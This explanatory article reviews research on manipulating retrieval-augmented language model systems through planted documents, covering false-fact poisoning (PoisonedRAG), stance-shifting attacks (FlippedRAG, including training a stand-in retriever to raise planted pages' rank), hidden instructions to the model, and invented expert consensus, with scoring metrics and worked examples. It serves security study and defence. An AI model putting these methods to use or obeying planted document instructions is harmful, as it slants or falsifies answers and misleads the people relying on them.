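# Opinion and cognitive manipulation of language models through retrieved documents

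## How a system that answers from retrieved documents can be influenced

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches documents relevant to a question, and a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text of its own) uses them to write an answer. A language model alone has no information from after its training, and it sometimes produces fluent but false statements. Giving it documents along with the question reduces both problems and costs less than retraining it. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which connected a language model to a searchable index of documents. RAG is now in everyday use, and Google describes it as a basis of AI Overviews and AI Mode, the written answers in its search engine.

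Anyone who can place or edit the documents that such a system retrieves can influence its answers. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that an attacker can do this without touching the model or the user's prompt. Most research on this danger concerns false facts, and opinion manipulation and cognitive manipulation have had less attention. Opinion manipulation moves answers towards a side the attacker chose, on questions that have no single checkable answer and on which informed people disagree. Cognitive manipulation interferes with how the model, or its reader, reasons from evidence to a conclusion. Both work through the retrieved documents, as false facts do.

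### From question to answer

A RAG system has three parts: a corpus, which is the collection of documents or web pages it can draw on; a retriever, which scores those documents for relevance to a question; and the language model. De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino (2024), in *Rag 'n Roll*, worked out a typical pipeline from the documentation of three popular software toolkits. Much of the work happens before anyone asks anything. The software downloads the documents and cuts them into chunks, by default about 1,000 characters long, with some overlap so that a cut does not destroy a useful passage. It then converts each chunk into a list of numbers and stores the list beside the text. When a question arrives, the retriever converts it in the same way and looks for the chunks whose numbers lie closest. Some systems add a second, slower and more accurate ranking. Finally the system copies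 the question and the best chunks into one prompt, and the model writes its answer. ("Document" below covers chunks too.)

Only the k highest-ranked documents, the top-k, reach the model, and k is small. The default in *Rag 'n Roll* is six. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Factual Yet One-Sided*, passed on five, and Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *FlippedRAG*, three. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, write the last step as

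y = F(q, R(q, D), P)

where F is the language model, y the answer, q the question, P the system's standing instructions, and R(q, D) the handful of documents that the retriever returns from the corpus D. The corpus enters the formula only through R. A document that ranks just below the cut-off has no more effect on that answer than one that nobody ever wrote.

### What the relevance score measures

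The list of numbers is a vector, which represents the content of a text as a position in space. In older systems, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces back to 1975, each number was the weight of one word or term. Current retrievers use an encoder, a neural network that learns from examples to place passages on similar topics near each other, even when their wording differs. Yang and colleagues used a retriever with 1,024 numbers per text. A person usually cannot interpret any one of these numbers alone, because the information is in the distances between vectors and their directions.

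*Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering* (2020) set out the scheme that many later systems follow, with one encoder for questions, another for passages, and the dot product as the measure of closeness. For a question vector q and a document vector d with n numbers each,

score(q, d) = q · d = q₁d₁ + q₂d₂ + … + qₙdₙ

The system computes the score by multiplying each number in the question's vector by the number at the same position in the document's vector and adding up the results. If the system first scales all vectors to length one, as Yang and colleagues did, the score equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and depends only on their directions.

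Suppose a resident asks whether the city should adopt a congestion charge, a fee for driving into the centre at busy hours. The corpus holds six documents on the subject. The table gives each document a made-up vector of two numbers to keep the arithmetic easy to follow. The question's vector is (0.9, 0.4).

| Document | Stance | Vector | Score | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the transport office's case for the charge | for | (0.80, 0.35) | 0.86 | 1 |
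| B: an encyclopaedia entry on how such charges work | neutral | (0.70, 0.45) | 0.81 | 2 |
| C: a shopkeepers' statement on lost trade | against | (0.70, 0.35) | 0.77 | 3 |
| D: a residents' group's post on cleaner air | for | (0.60, 0.50) | 0.74 | 4 |
| E: a newspaper column on the cost to low-paid drivers | against | (0.50, 0.60) | 0.69 | 5 |
| F: minutes of a council meeting | neutral | (0.60, 0.10) | 0.58 | 6 |

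Document D, for instance, scores 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.74, which is 0.03 below the third-highest score. With k = 3, the model therefore reads only A, B and C, of which one is for the charge, one is neutral and one is against.

The residents' group now gives its post a new heading, closer to the way people phrase the question, and leaves the arguments unchanged. The encoder places the edited post at (0.7, 0.5), and its score rises to 0.83, which moves it from fourth to second. A stays first, B falls to third, and C falls to fourth, so the model no longer receives it. The model now receives two documents in favour, one neutral document, and no objection. If "for" counts as +1, neutral as 0 and "against" as −1, the average stance of the three retrieved documents has risen from 0 to +0.67, while the average over all six is still 0. The shopkeepers' statement remains in the corpus, and the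 system would still retrieve it for a question about shops.

The scoring does nothing to prevent this. It measures how well a document fits the question, and a good argument against the charge fits about as well as a good argument for it. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026) note in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions* that two documents with opposing views on one topic may share most of their vocabulary and so be close together in the vector space. Unlike the table above, the retriever does not record stance separately.

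Even without an attack, the retrieved documents often leave out some perspectives. Chen and Choi (2024), in *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, collected about 3,000 contested questions with an average of 2.3 perspectives each, and checked whether the retrieved documents covered all the perspectives on each question. The best combination they tried, a strong retriever with a large snapshot of the web, did so for about 40 per cent of the questions. The same retriever managed 18 per cent when Wikipedia was the corpus, so part of the shortfall depends on which documents are available. Because the selection an attacker tries to influence is often already slanted, an experiment has to compare answers before and after the attack to measure how much of the slant the attacker caused.

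### Who can change the corpus

Who can influence the system depends on where its documents come from. In *PoisonedRAG*, an early and much-cited attack using false facts, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) note that an attacker can edit Wikipedia pages, publish fake news or set up a website, and that an insider can add texts to a company's private knowledge base. They cite an estimate, which they call conservative, that an attacker could maliciously edit 6.5 per cent of Wikipedia's documents. Forum users and other contributors to public platforms have the same kind of access to any system that draws on those platforms. Google tells website owners that its AI features can show what people say in blogs, videos and forum discussions. It adds that seeking inauthentic mentions "isn't as helpful as it might seem", because its ranking favours high-quality content and other systems block spam. Google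 is describing its own filters here, and it does not claim that such mentions have no effect.

An outsider may be able to add documents to a private corpus. De Stefano and colleagues give the example of Google's Gemini assistant using a user's Gmail inbox to answer her questions. An attacker needs no access beyond the ability to send her an e-mail claiming that one of her contacts has a new address. From then on, when she asks for that contact's address, the assistant gives her the attacker's.

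In each of these cases, the attacker manipulates what the system retrieves without changing the retriever or the language model. Poisoning the training data, by contrast, changes the model itself, so the effect does not depend on any document being in the corpus when a user asks a question.

### The black-box attacker and the usual limits

Researchers describe attackers by what they know and what they can do. The most relevant here is the black-box attacker, who can query the system and add documents to its corpus but cannot see or change its models. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the system without limit but alter only a fixed number of documents, and who knows which topics users will ask about because he picks the topic himself. De Stefano and colleagues assume an attacker who can guess a likely question, though not its exact wording, and who does not know which models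 or settings the system uses.

Papers define "black-box" differently, so two success rates for black-box attacks may rest on quite different assumptions. The black-box attacker of Zou and colleagues cannot query the retriever or the language model and cannot read the corpus, which makes the attacker much weaker. They also test a white-box attacker, who knows the retriever's internal parameters. This is plausible because many systems use retrievers that anyone can download.

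Experimenters also set low caps on the number of documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) allows one constructed document per target question. Zou and colleagues used five per question in a corpus of 2,681,468 texts and obtained the false answer they wanted for 97 per cent of the questions in one of their datasets. Chen and colleagues used between three and ten, in a corpus of about 500,000.

The influence of planted documents depends on how many other documents cover the same subject and how many documents the system retrieves. Five texts in 2.7 million is only about two in a million, but nearly all of the corpus has nothing to do with the question and never competes for a place. The contested topics of Chen and colleagues had about 30 relevant passages each. If their three to ten documents are a count per topic, as the design suggests, the attacker controlled roughly a tenth to a third of the relevant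 passages and, with k = 3, had enough documents to fill every place. Yang and colleagues report the share itself, which is more informative. The two to seven one-sided documents they added per topic made up between 6.4 and 18.9 per cent of the debate documents on that topic.

An attacker's page presumably faces much more competition on the open web than in these test collections if the question is widely discussed, but it may face less if the question is obscure and local, such as one about a single city's congestion charge. Google says that its AI features turn one question into several related queries and search for each. An attacker cannot know those queries in advance, but a page that would not be retrieved for the original question might be retrieved for one of them.

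### Three points at which influence acts

A document in the corpus has no effect on an answer until the retriever selects it. An attacker can try to influence which documents the retriever selects, how the model uses them, and how the reader responds to the answer.

The congestion-charge example involves influence on selection alone. Whatever a text contains, it must be in the top-k retrieved results to affect the answer. Zou and colleagues call this the retrieval condition, and much of the technical work on attacks goes into meeting it.

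Their second requirement, the generation condition, is that the text must lead the model to the intended answer once retrieved. Retrieval does not guarantee this. De Stefano and colleagues ran existing attacks through complete systems and found that most were good at raising a document's rank, yet succeeded in only about 40 per cent of cases. Counting answers that contained both the attacker's claim and the correct one could raise the figure to 60 per cent. Unoptimised documents did about as well when the attacker placed two or more of them. Extra copies of the correct information in the corpus made the attacks less effective.

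Models can also answer differently when given the same documents. Yang and colleagues gave four models the same retrieved documents, from a corpus to which they had added only arguments against the positions in question, and scored the answers from −1 (all against) to +1 (all for). DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged −0.42 and Gemma-4-31B only −0.10. This difference arose after retrieval, but some of it may come from leanings the models already had, which the score does not separate from the effect of the documents. In the congestion-charge case, one model might report the two favourable documents as the state of the debate, while another might add from its training that shopkeepers often object.

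The third point lies outside the software. The resident who asked about the charge sees an answer, perhaps with links she can follow to check a statement, but not that a statement from the shopkeepers ranked fourth. Agrawal and colleagues observe that even when a system retrieves diverse opinions, users cannot tell how it weighed them. A reader may discount a one-sided answer, ask a second question, or adopt the view, and only experiments with people can show which happens. Chen and colleagues included human participants and report a 20 per cent shift in what they call user cognition.

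## How false facts, slanted opinions and distorted reasoning differ as attacks

Suppose a company with several car parks in the city centre wants the congestion charge to fail. It can publish web pages, which the system that residents consult might retrieve. The company could try to make the system report the wrong fee (factual fabrication), or lean towards no when asked whether the city should adopt the charge (opinion manipulation). It could also leave the fee and the arguments alone, and try to make the system, or the residents who read its answers, distrust the transport office's traffic counts (cognitive manipulation). A researcher needs different evidence to show that each attack has worked.

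Let D be the corpus before the attack and D′ the corpus after it. Let y and y′ be the system's answers to the same question using D and D′, respectively.

Factual fabrication requires a question with a checkable answer, a. The attacker picks a different answer, a′, and succeeds if y′ gives a′. If the council's proposal sets the fee at €5 a day and the system reports €15, the council's minutes are enough to show the error.

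Opinion manipulation requires a contested question and a score for the answer's stance, s(y), such as the scale from −1 (against) to +1 (for). The attacker picks a side, t, and succeeds if s(y′) is closer to t than s(y) was. Chen and colleagues set a stricter condition, that the answer must change from another stance to the chosen one. To test either condition, the researcher needs the answers without and with the attack, y and y′.

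Cognitive manipulation is harder to identify. A conclusion depends on the evidence and on how much weight each piece gets. The attack succeeds if it changes that weight, or how certain the conclusion sounds, without supplying a good reason. Two answers that oppose the charge would get identical stance scores even if one treated the transport office's traffic count as the best evidence available and the other dismissed it as propaganda. A researcher would have to vary the evidence and see how the answer changes to find the attack. The definition applies equally to a reader who comes away from an accurate answer trusting the wrong source.

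The condition about good reasons is needed because people and models should reweigh evidence when they learn something relevant about it. If the transport office did miscount the cars, a page reporting the mistake gives everyone a good reason to rely less on the office's figures, but a page that invents the mistake or presents a trivial one as proof of dishonesty gives no such reason.

### Aims and means

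These definitions concern what the attacker wants to change, and an attacker can make any of the three changes in several ways. The goal and the method are easy to confuse. *Epistemic Bias Injection* (Wu and Saxena, 2025) describes opinion manipulation as an attack whose passages are factually correct. That is true of the attack in the paper, but an attacker can also shift opinions with lies.

An attacker can plant four kinds of content: false statements, true statements selected to favour one side, framed facts, and instructions to the model. Framing presents the same information in a way that changes its effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a surgeon who cites a 90 per cent survival rate instead of a 10 per cent fatality rate; some evidence suggests that patients who hear the first figure choose the operation more often.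 Researchers call planting instructions that direct what the model writes prompt injection. Zou and colleagues distinguish it from their own attack, which plants claims about the world, and cite earlier work in which detectors found injected instructions with few mistakes.

The table below pairs each aim with each means, using the car-park company as the attacker. It is an aid to analysis, not a standard classification from the literature.

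| Means | Aim: a checkable answer (the daily fee) | Aim: a stance (whether to adopt the charge) | Aim: a way of reasoning (how much each source counts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False statements | A page gives the fee as €15 | A page reports shop closures that never happened | A page invents a scandal over the traffic counts |
| Selected true statements | A page mentions the €15 penalty for late payment and omits the €5 fee | Several pages report real losses in shops, and none reports lighter traffic | A page lists the transport office's past errors and none of the shopkeepers' |
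| Framing | A page gives only the yearly cost, €1,200 | A page calls the charge a tax on going to work | A page tells one shop's ruin so vividly that it outweighs the traffic counts |
| Instructions to the model | Hidden text directs the model to state €15 | Hidden text directs the model to argue against the charge | Hidden text directs the model to disregard official sources |

The table omits retrieval because every cell depends on it. Some cells are more promising for the attacker than others. Framing, for example, rarely produces a false answer by itself. A €5 daily fee adds up to €1,200 a year over 240 working days, so an answer that repeats the annual figure is correct, even if it looks alarming.

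A single attack can also use one of these effects to produce another. The company might discredit the traffic counts only to turn the answers against the charge. In that case it wants to change the stance, and distorting the reasoning is how it does so. If it would be satisfied once residents distrusted the transport office on every subject, distorting the reasoning is the aim itself. An outside observer may be unable to tell which aim the company had, but a researcher designing an experiment has to choose one, because the choice determines what to measure.

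Published attacks also combine these categories. *One Shot Dominance* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a single poisoned document to produce a wrong answer to a factual question. According to *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), that document aligns with the question, builds a coherent chain of supporting evidence, and adds signs of authority to make the claim credible. The aim is an ordinary false fact, but part of the method is to influence how much the model relies on the text it retrieves.

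### PoisonedRAG as the model of fabrication

PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues released in February 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025, shaped much of the research on planted documents. The attacker chooses a question and a false answer. In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI and the false answer is Tim Cook, then the head of Apple. Each planted text has one part that resembles the question, to meet the retrieval condition, and another that asserts the false answer in fluent prose written by a language model, to meet the generation condition.

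They drew 100 questions from each of three standard collections and had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each, which they checked by hand. The largest corpus held 8.8 million texts. The system passed five documents to the model, as many as the attacker planted for each question. Success is the share of the M questions for which the answer contains the attacker's choice:

attack success rate = (1/M) × (number of questions i for which y′ᵢ contains a′ᵢ)

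With PaLM 2, a 2023 Google model, the black-box attack succeeded on 97, 99 and 91 per cent of the questions in the three collections. Without an attack, the same system answered 70, 80 and 83 per cent correctly. The texts planted in the black-box attack changed none of the answers to 1,000 questions that the attacker had not chosen.

In the first collection, the attack worked best with both parts. When the planted text consisted of the question alone, the retriever selected it every time, but the system gave the false answer for only 3 per cent of the questions. When the text asserted the false answer without the part that resembles the question, success fell to 69 per cent, because about half of the planted texts no longer reached the model. In the second collection, the assertion alone did as well as the complete text, apparently because the questions were easy to match without the added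 part.

These figures come from conditions that favour the attacker. In the first collection, 96 per cent of the documents that reached the model were planted. The experiment measures how a model answers when it reads almost only the attacker's texts, and is weaker evidence of how it chooses between conflicting sources. The automatic scoring would also count an answer as a success if it mentioned the false name in order to reject it. When the researchers read the answers themselves, the success rate against GPT-4 in the first collection was 92 per cent, compared with 97 per cent by the automatic count.

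Hu and colleagues argue that attacks of this type lose much of their force in realistic systems, because dividing documents into chunks may cut a planted text in two and users phrase questions in ways the attacker did not foresee. They found that even slight rewording could halve an attack's effectiveness. They were presenting a competing attack, so they had an interest in showing that earlier ones were weak. Zou and colleagues had measured a smaller drop, from 97 to 87 per cent, when they reworded the questions in their first collection. Later work reduced the number of documents required. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) restricts the attacker to one text per question, as Chang and colleagues do, and still reports better results than earlier attacks.

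Zou and colleagues used questions with specific factual answers to measure success quantitatively. This choice helps explain why research began with false facts, even though the worry was always wider. Their list of dangers includes a system that recommends one brand over others, and there is often no single correct answer about which product to buy. PoisonedRAG can also be used to promote a brand, and Chen and colleagues later used it to change stances on contested questions.

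Causing a factual error and shifting an opinion make different demands on an attacker. Chen and colleagues also tried GARAG, an attack designed to make a system give any wrong answer. It changed the stance as intended for only 10 to 13 per cent of their topics. They attribute this partly to the narrower target, since almost any error counts as success in GARAG's original task, while an opinion attack must produce a particular stance. GARAG also relies on internal values from the retriever and the model, which a black-box attacker lacks, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the aim.

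### How published classifications treat opinion

Tran and colleagues sort attacks by three objectives in their August 2026 survey. Accuracy attacks induce incorrect or harmful outputs. Fairness attacks create or amplify disparities between demographic groups, such as those defined by gender, race or age. Privacy attacks extract confidential information from the corpus. Their reference list includes a paper on opinion manipulation, but that kind of attack does not clearly fit any of the three definitions. An answer that reports only the shopkeepers' losses can be free of errors, treat men and women alike, and reveal nothing confidential. It could count as an accuracy attack if one-sided answers were considered inaccurate, but accuracy would then have to cover emphasis and omission as well as error.

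Hu and colleagues do give opinion its own category. Their attack supports three objectives: making the system return a chosen false answer, biasing its answer to a question that has no standard answer, and inducing hallucination, where the attacker specifies which answers the system should avoid and accepts any falsehood instead. The first and third both fall in the column for checkable answers in the grid above. Hu and colleagues have no separate category for attacks on reasoning.

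Chen and colleagues come closer to one in a table that compares attacks by "depth", or how far an attack penetrates cognition. They place two earlier attacks at the level of sentiment and their own at the deeper level of perspectives. The ranking suggests they regard emotion and opinion as points on one scale. But an emotional appeal can change how readers weigh evidence without determining which side they take, so the two are better treated separately.

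The term "cognitive manipulation" has no settled meaning in this literature. Chen and colleagues use "effective cognitive manipulation" to describe their finding that participants who read manipulated answers moved towards the attacker's side. An earlier paper from the same group, *Black-Box Opinion Manipulation Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation of Large Language Models* (2024), warns that opinion manipulation can cause "cognitive changes" in users. In both papers, "cognitive" refers to what happens to people after the stance of an answer has changed. The participants' new opinions could result from distorted reasoning or equally from sound reasoning about a one-sided set of facts. A resident who reads three true reports of lost trade and nothing about lighter traffic may draw the conclusion that those reports support. To show cognitive manipulation in the sense defined here, an experiment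 would have to measure how readers judged the evidence as well as what they concluded.

Wu and Saxena's term "epistemic bias" is confusing in a similar way. "Epistemic" means concerned with knowledge and its justification, but they measure how strongly a passage supports or opposes a position. So their attack is a form of opinion manipulation that uses selected true statements.

### Can fact-checking catch a slanted answer?

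Several of these papers contend that defences based on fact-checking do not work against opinion manipulation. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Topic-FlipRAG*, an attack that aims at a whole set of related questions, call such defences insufficient for opinion questions, which require a model to reason about several perspectives. Wu and Saxena add that such questions have no correct answer for an automated checker to enforce. The argument can be set out as follows:

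1. A fact-check takes the claims in a text one at a time and compares each with trusted evidence.
2. An answer can favour one side of a contested question although every claim in it passes that comparison.
3. An attacker can produce such an answer by planting documents.
4. Therefore a fact-check can pass an answer that an attacker has slanted.

The argument is valid, but it establishes only that some slanted answers would pass a fact-check. For fact-checking to miss all opinion manipulation, every such attack would have to avoid falsehood, and nothing requires attackers to do so. If the company reports shop closures that never happened in order to promote a stance, a check of the business register would expose the lie.

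A more serious objection is that many contested questions rest largely on empirical claims, as Wu and Saxena's own examples show. One is whether the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer, is safe for adolescents. Before the attack, the answer describes an established safety record from extensive trials and millions of doses. After it, the answer says that the vaccine is generally considered safe but adds that some experts have concerns about persistent fatigue and possible long-term effects. Someone checking each claim might find that a person with credentials has indeed voiced such concerns, but would reject the answer if they checked whether the evidence supports the impression it leaves. Safety is a medical question and can have a neutral answer. The question of whether cryptocurrency is a safe investment is similar, since large gains by early investors are not evidence of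 safety. Only their third example, whether to impose stricter carbon regulations, resembles the congestion charge.

Even the congestion charge is partly an empirical matter. People can measure how traffic, air quality and shop takings change after a city introduces a charge. A checker could break the question into these parts and compare the answer with what happened in other cities. But measurement can't settle whether cleaner air is worth the cost to low-paid drivers.

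A checker can also look for omissions. In the earlier example, it could compare the answer with all six documents and notice that the answer mentions neither the shopkeepers' statement nor the column on low-paid drivers. If the first premise is meant to rule out this kind of check, it is too narrow. But the check needs two things that an ordinary fact-check does not. The first is a record that the attacker has not also filled with its own material. If the company has published forty pages, comparing the answer with "everything written on the subject" may confirm the slant. The second is a standard for which omissions matter, since an answer of a few sentences omits nearly everything. Leaving out a false rumour improves an answer, but deciding what else it may leave out already requires some idea of what a fair answer is.

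The argument therefore holds for checks that examine one claim at a time. Checks on overall impression and coverage catch some of what these miss. They help most when a dispute is mainly about facts, and least when people accept the same facts but disagree about their importance.

False facts may be harder to catch than the contrast with opinions suggests. Chen and colleagues regard attacks on factual questions as less damaging because fact-checking and advanced models can correct the errors. That is plausible for the name of a famous chief executive, but a model is unlikely to have learned one city's proposed fee in training. The only reliable source for the fee may be the minutes that ranked sixth and never reached the model, and somebody would have to find them to check the answer.

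### Advocacy, search optimisation and manipulation

Everyone who publishes an opinion about the congestion charge hopes to influence someone. If any one-sided page that changed an answer counted as an attack, the residents' group that gave its post a clearer heading in the earlier example would be an attacker. Philosophers have tried to distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion, but mostly in cases where one person influences another.

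Defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason makes the category either too narrow or too broad. Taken literally, the definition covers only something like subliminal advertising, if it worked as people imagine, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that flattery and guilt trips would not qualify. If it covers any influence that is not purely rational, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing well for an interview. The philosopher Joseph Raz suggested a more promising version, that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This is close to cognitive manipulation as defined above, and both definitions require first knowing what an undistorted way of deciding would be.

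Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum propose a different test. They define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The usual objection is that this test is too narrow, because nagging and peer pressure are manipulative but visible. For retrieved documents, the test is too broad. Almost all influence is hidden, because the resident never sees how the retriever ranked the documents. If that were enough, every page that affected an answer would be manipulative, including pages written by people who had never heard of RAG.

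According to accounts based on trickery, a manipulator tries to give someone a false belief, an unwarranted emotion or a bad reason disguised as a good one. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls this the most influential account, though it also criticises it. The account suits retrieved documents better than a test of visibility does, because it doesn't make a publisher responsible for what the software hides. It also explains how someone can manipulate with accurate statements. Someone who knows that most of the evidence points one way, and publishes only the exceptions so that readers will think otherwise, is trying to produce a false belief without stating one. The account is hard to apply in practice, because an operator who finds a one-sided page in the corpus cannot see whether its author believes it.

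A retriever must select something, but that does not justify every method of getting a page selected. Defenders of search optimisation, the practice of editing pages so that search engines rank them higher, argue that some page has to come first. Defenders of deliberate framing argue similarly that a doctor has to mention either survival or death first. The Encyclopedia replies that passengers on a crowded train are bound to bump into one another, but that this does not excuse a man who uses the crush to push a rival for a job out of the door. A reasonable distinction is whether the edit also helps the reader. A heading in plain language helps people as well as the retriever. Chen and colleagues, who compare their attack to "black-hat" optimisation, the kind that breaks search engines' rules, add strings of words designed to raise the relevance score and escape human notice.

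Suppose the residents' group's page now ranks first. The group gives its name, believes its arguments and makes no false claims. This is advocacy under the trickery account, and also under a sensible version of the hidden-influence account, because the group conceals nothing. The model's answer may still be as one-sided as if the car-park company had attacked from the other side. An operator who wants balanced answers has reason to correct the answer in both cases, but has reason to treat the publisher as an adversary only in the company's case. The group's conduct would no longer count as advocacy if it published the same post under ten invented names, because readers and models would then mistake one source for ten.

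An invented expert consensus counts as manipulation on any of these accounts, but it can be hard to refute. Suppose the company's page states that most transport economists oppose the charge, when no survey of them exists. The statement is false or at least baseless, it aims at a stance, and it exploits the usually good habit of deferring to experts. A checker could refute a specific claim, such as a percentage from a named survey, but a vague reference to experts who disagree is almost impossible to refute, because there may always be some. Such a reference can also change a model's answers. In one of their comparison attacks, Chen and colleagues added to documents on the opposing side a fixed sentence saying that unnamed experts dispute them. This changed the stance as intended on 40 per cent of topics (12 of 30) when the target was support and on 27 per cent (8 of 30) when it was opposition.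 The documents were otherwise unchanged, so the model had only a new and unsupported reason to discount them. Chen and colleagues class the method as opinion manipulation, which correctly describes its aim, but it seems to work by changing how the model weighs the evidence.

Now suppose the company pays for an "independent" guide to driving in the city. The guide mentions the cost of the charge on every page, but it is accurate and would pass a fact-check. The company conceals its own role, and with it a good reason for readers to be cautious. Some philosophers think manipulation consists in this kind of gap between the intention a person displays and the one he has. A label such as "sponsored" would disclose the payment to anyone who visits the page, but perhaps not to someone who reads a model's answer based on it. If the label is at the top and the software cuts the text into chunks, the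 model may receive a passage from the middle with no sign that anyone paid for it. The resident would then be reading a disguised advertisement even though the advertiser had disclosed it.

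## Shifting the stance of answers to contested questions

An attack on opinion leaves no false name or number to look for, so researchers use a classifier to label each answer's stance as opposing, neutral or supporting, and compare the labels with and without the attack. Papers calculate different measures from these labels, and the choice of measure affects how powerful an attack appears.

### Scoring a change of stance

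Chen and colleagues write the attacker's objective as the share of answers that end up on the chosen side:

share on target = (1/M) × (number of questions i for which s(y′ᵢ) = t)

As before, M is the number of questions, y′ᵢ is the answer to question i after the attack, s is its stance and t is the attacker's side. Some answers may have taken that side even without the attack, so Chen and colleagues also report two figures that compare each answer with the original, yᵢ. They number the stances 0 for opposing, 1 for neutral and 2 for supporting.

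The opinion manipulation success rate (OMSR) is the share of answers that moved closer to t:

OMSR = (1/M) × (number of questions i for which |s(y′ᵢ) − t| < |s(yᵢ) − t|)

The average stance variation (ASV) is the mean distance that answers moved towards t, with movement away from t counting as negative:

ASV = (1/M) × (sum over all i of |s(yᵢ) − t| − |s(y′ᵢ) − t|)

Suppose the car-park company wants the system to oppose six transport measures, so that t = 0.

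| Should the city … | Before | After | Movement towards t |
|---|---|---|---|
| adopt a congestion charge? | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| close the old town to cars? | 2 | 0 | +2 |
| add bus lanes? | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| lower the speed limit? | 2 | 1 | +1 |
| remove street parking? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| build more cycle lanes? | 1 | 2 | −1 |

Three of the six answers now oppose the measure, so the share on target is 50 per cent, up from 17 per cent. The OMSR is 4/6, or 67 per cent, because it counts the two answers that moved from support to opposition and the two that moved only from support to neutral. It is more lenient than the objective, which requires the answer to reach the chosen side. The ASV is (2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/6 = 0.83.

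The OMSR counts the answer on street parking as a failure, although it already took the company's side. If any answers start on the attacker's side, the OMSR cannot reach 100 per cent. The answer on cycle lanes moved away from t, which lowers the ASV but does not affect the OMSR. A system may also answer the same question differently from one day to the next, and this random variation moves some answers towards t and others away from it. These movements roughly cancel in the ASV, but the OMSR counts only movement towards t, so it can be slightly positive without any attack.

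### FlippedRAG and the single question

FlippedRAG promotes documents that already argue for the attacker's side, without changing their arguments. It automatically searches for added wording that raises their rank, as the residents' group's new heading did. But black-box attackers cannot see the retriever's scores, so they cannot tell which wording helps.

Chen and colleagues get round this by training a stand-in, an openly available ranking model, to imitate the hidden retriever. An attacker can collect training examples if he can get the system to repeat the passages it has retrieved, as ChatGPT with web search did in trials in March 2025. The passages it repeats must have outranked those it left out, so Chen and colleagues paired them with less relevant ones and trained the stand-in to score the retrieved passage higher. After training, the stand-in and the hidden retriever shared roughly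 57 to 63 per cent of their ten highest-ranked documents. Because the attacker can inspect the stand-in, he can calculate which short additions would raise a document's score there. He then relies on the same additions working on the hidden retriever.

The attack was tested on 30 topics drawn at random from ProCon.org, a website that collects arguments on both sides of public controversies, such as whether abortion should be legal. Each test used three to ten altered documents, with k = 3. The answers came from three open models that are small by current standards: Llama-3 with 8 billion parameters, Vicuna with 13 billion, and Mixtral 8x7B. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, classified the stance of each answer.

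The OMSR ranged from 30 to 57 per cent across four retrievers, three answering models and both directions. The table gives the results for Llama-3, including the OMSR when the attacker used the ranking model without first training it to imitate the hidden retriever.

| Retriever | Target stance | OMSR, untrained stand-in | OMSR, trained stand-in | ASV, trained stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever | for | 43% | 53% | 0.67 |
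| Contriever | against | 40% | 53% | 0.70 |
| Co-Condenser | for | 23% | 43% | 0.30 |
| Co-Condenser | against | 20% | 33% | 0.27 |
| ANCE | for | 43% | 53% | 0.47 |
| ANCE | against | 30% | 37% | 0.37 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | for | 23% | 30% | 0.30 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | against | 23% | 40% | 0.33 |

These percentages are out of 30 topics, so 53 per cent is 16 topics and 30 per cent is 9. Training the stand-in added two to six topics. To estimate chance variation, Chen and colleagues put each question to the unaltered system twice. By the same measure, 6.7 to 10 per cent of the answers changed (two or three topics), and the ASV stayed between −0.03 and 0.07. Even the attack's weakest result is well above that level, although a single repetition with one retriever gives only a rough estimate of chance variation.

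The two measures together also show how far the answers moved. With Contriever and a target of support, 16 answers moved in the intended direction, and an ASV of 0.67 means a net movement of 20 steps. If no answer moved the other way, 12 of the 16 moved one step and only four moved two, from opposition to support. With ANCE, 16 answers also moved towards support, but the net movement was only 14 steps, so other answers must have moved at least two steps in the wrong direction. Most of FlippedRAG's successes were probably shifts to or from neutral, not the full reversals its name suggests.

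The attack works by changing which documents the model reads. With Contriever, the share of the three retrieved documents that supported the wanted side rose by 0.37, or about one document per question. With Qwen3-Embedding-4B, the most recent of the four retrievers, it rose by only 0.11 to 0.16, or less than half a document per question, yet 30 to 40 per cent of Llama-3's answers moved. The effect grew as Chen and colleagues increased the number of altered documents from one to ten, but more slowly after three, since three could already fill all three places. Enlarging the corpus from 2,000 to 100,000 documents weakened the attack only slightly, probably because the added documents came from a general collection of search passages and few concerned these topics.

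### Simpler attacks did about as well

Chen and colleagues also used PoisonedRAG to shift the stance of answers, by planting machine-written texts that contain the question and argue for an extreme view. It did better than FlippedRAG on most measures. When the target stance was opposition, PoisonedRAG moved more of the answers (an OMSR of 67 per cent against 53) and had the higher ASV (0.83 against 0.70). When the target was support, PoisonedRAG had the higher ASV (0.76 against 0.70), but FlippedRAG had the higher OMSR (63 per cent against 57).

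Even that one lead is doubtful, because Chen and colleagues report two OMSR figures for FlippedRAG in this setting (Contriever, Llama-3, a target of support). The figure is 63.3 per cent in their comparison with other attacks and 53.3 per cent in their main results. They do not explain the difference, which amounts to three topics. With the lower figure, PoisonedRAG would lead on every measure that they report for both attacks. The argument for FlippedRAG is therefore that it is less conspicuous than PoisonedRAG, whose documents are easy to spot because they contain the user's exact question.

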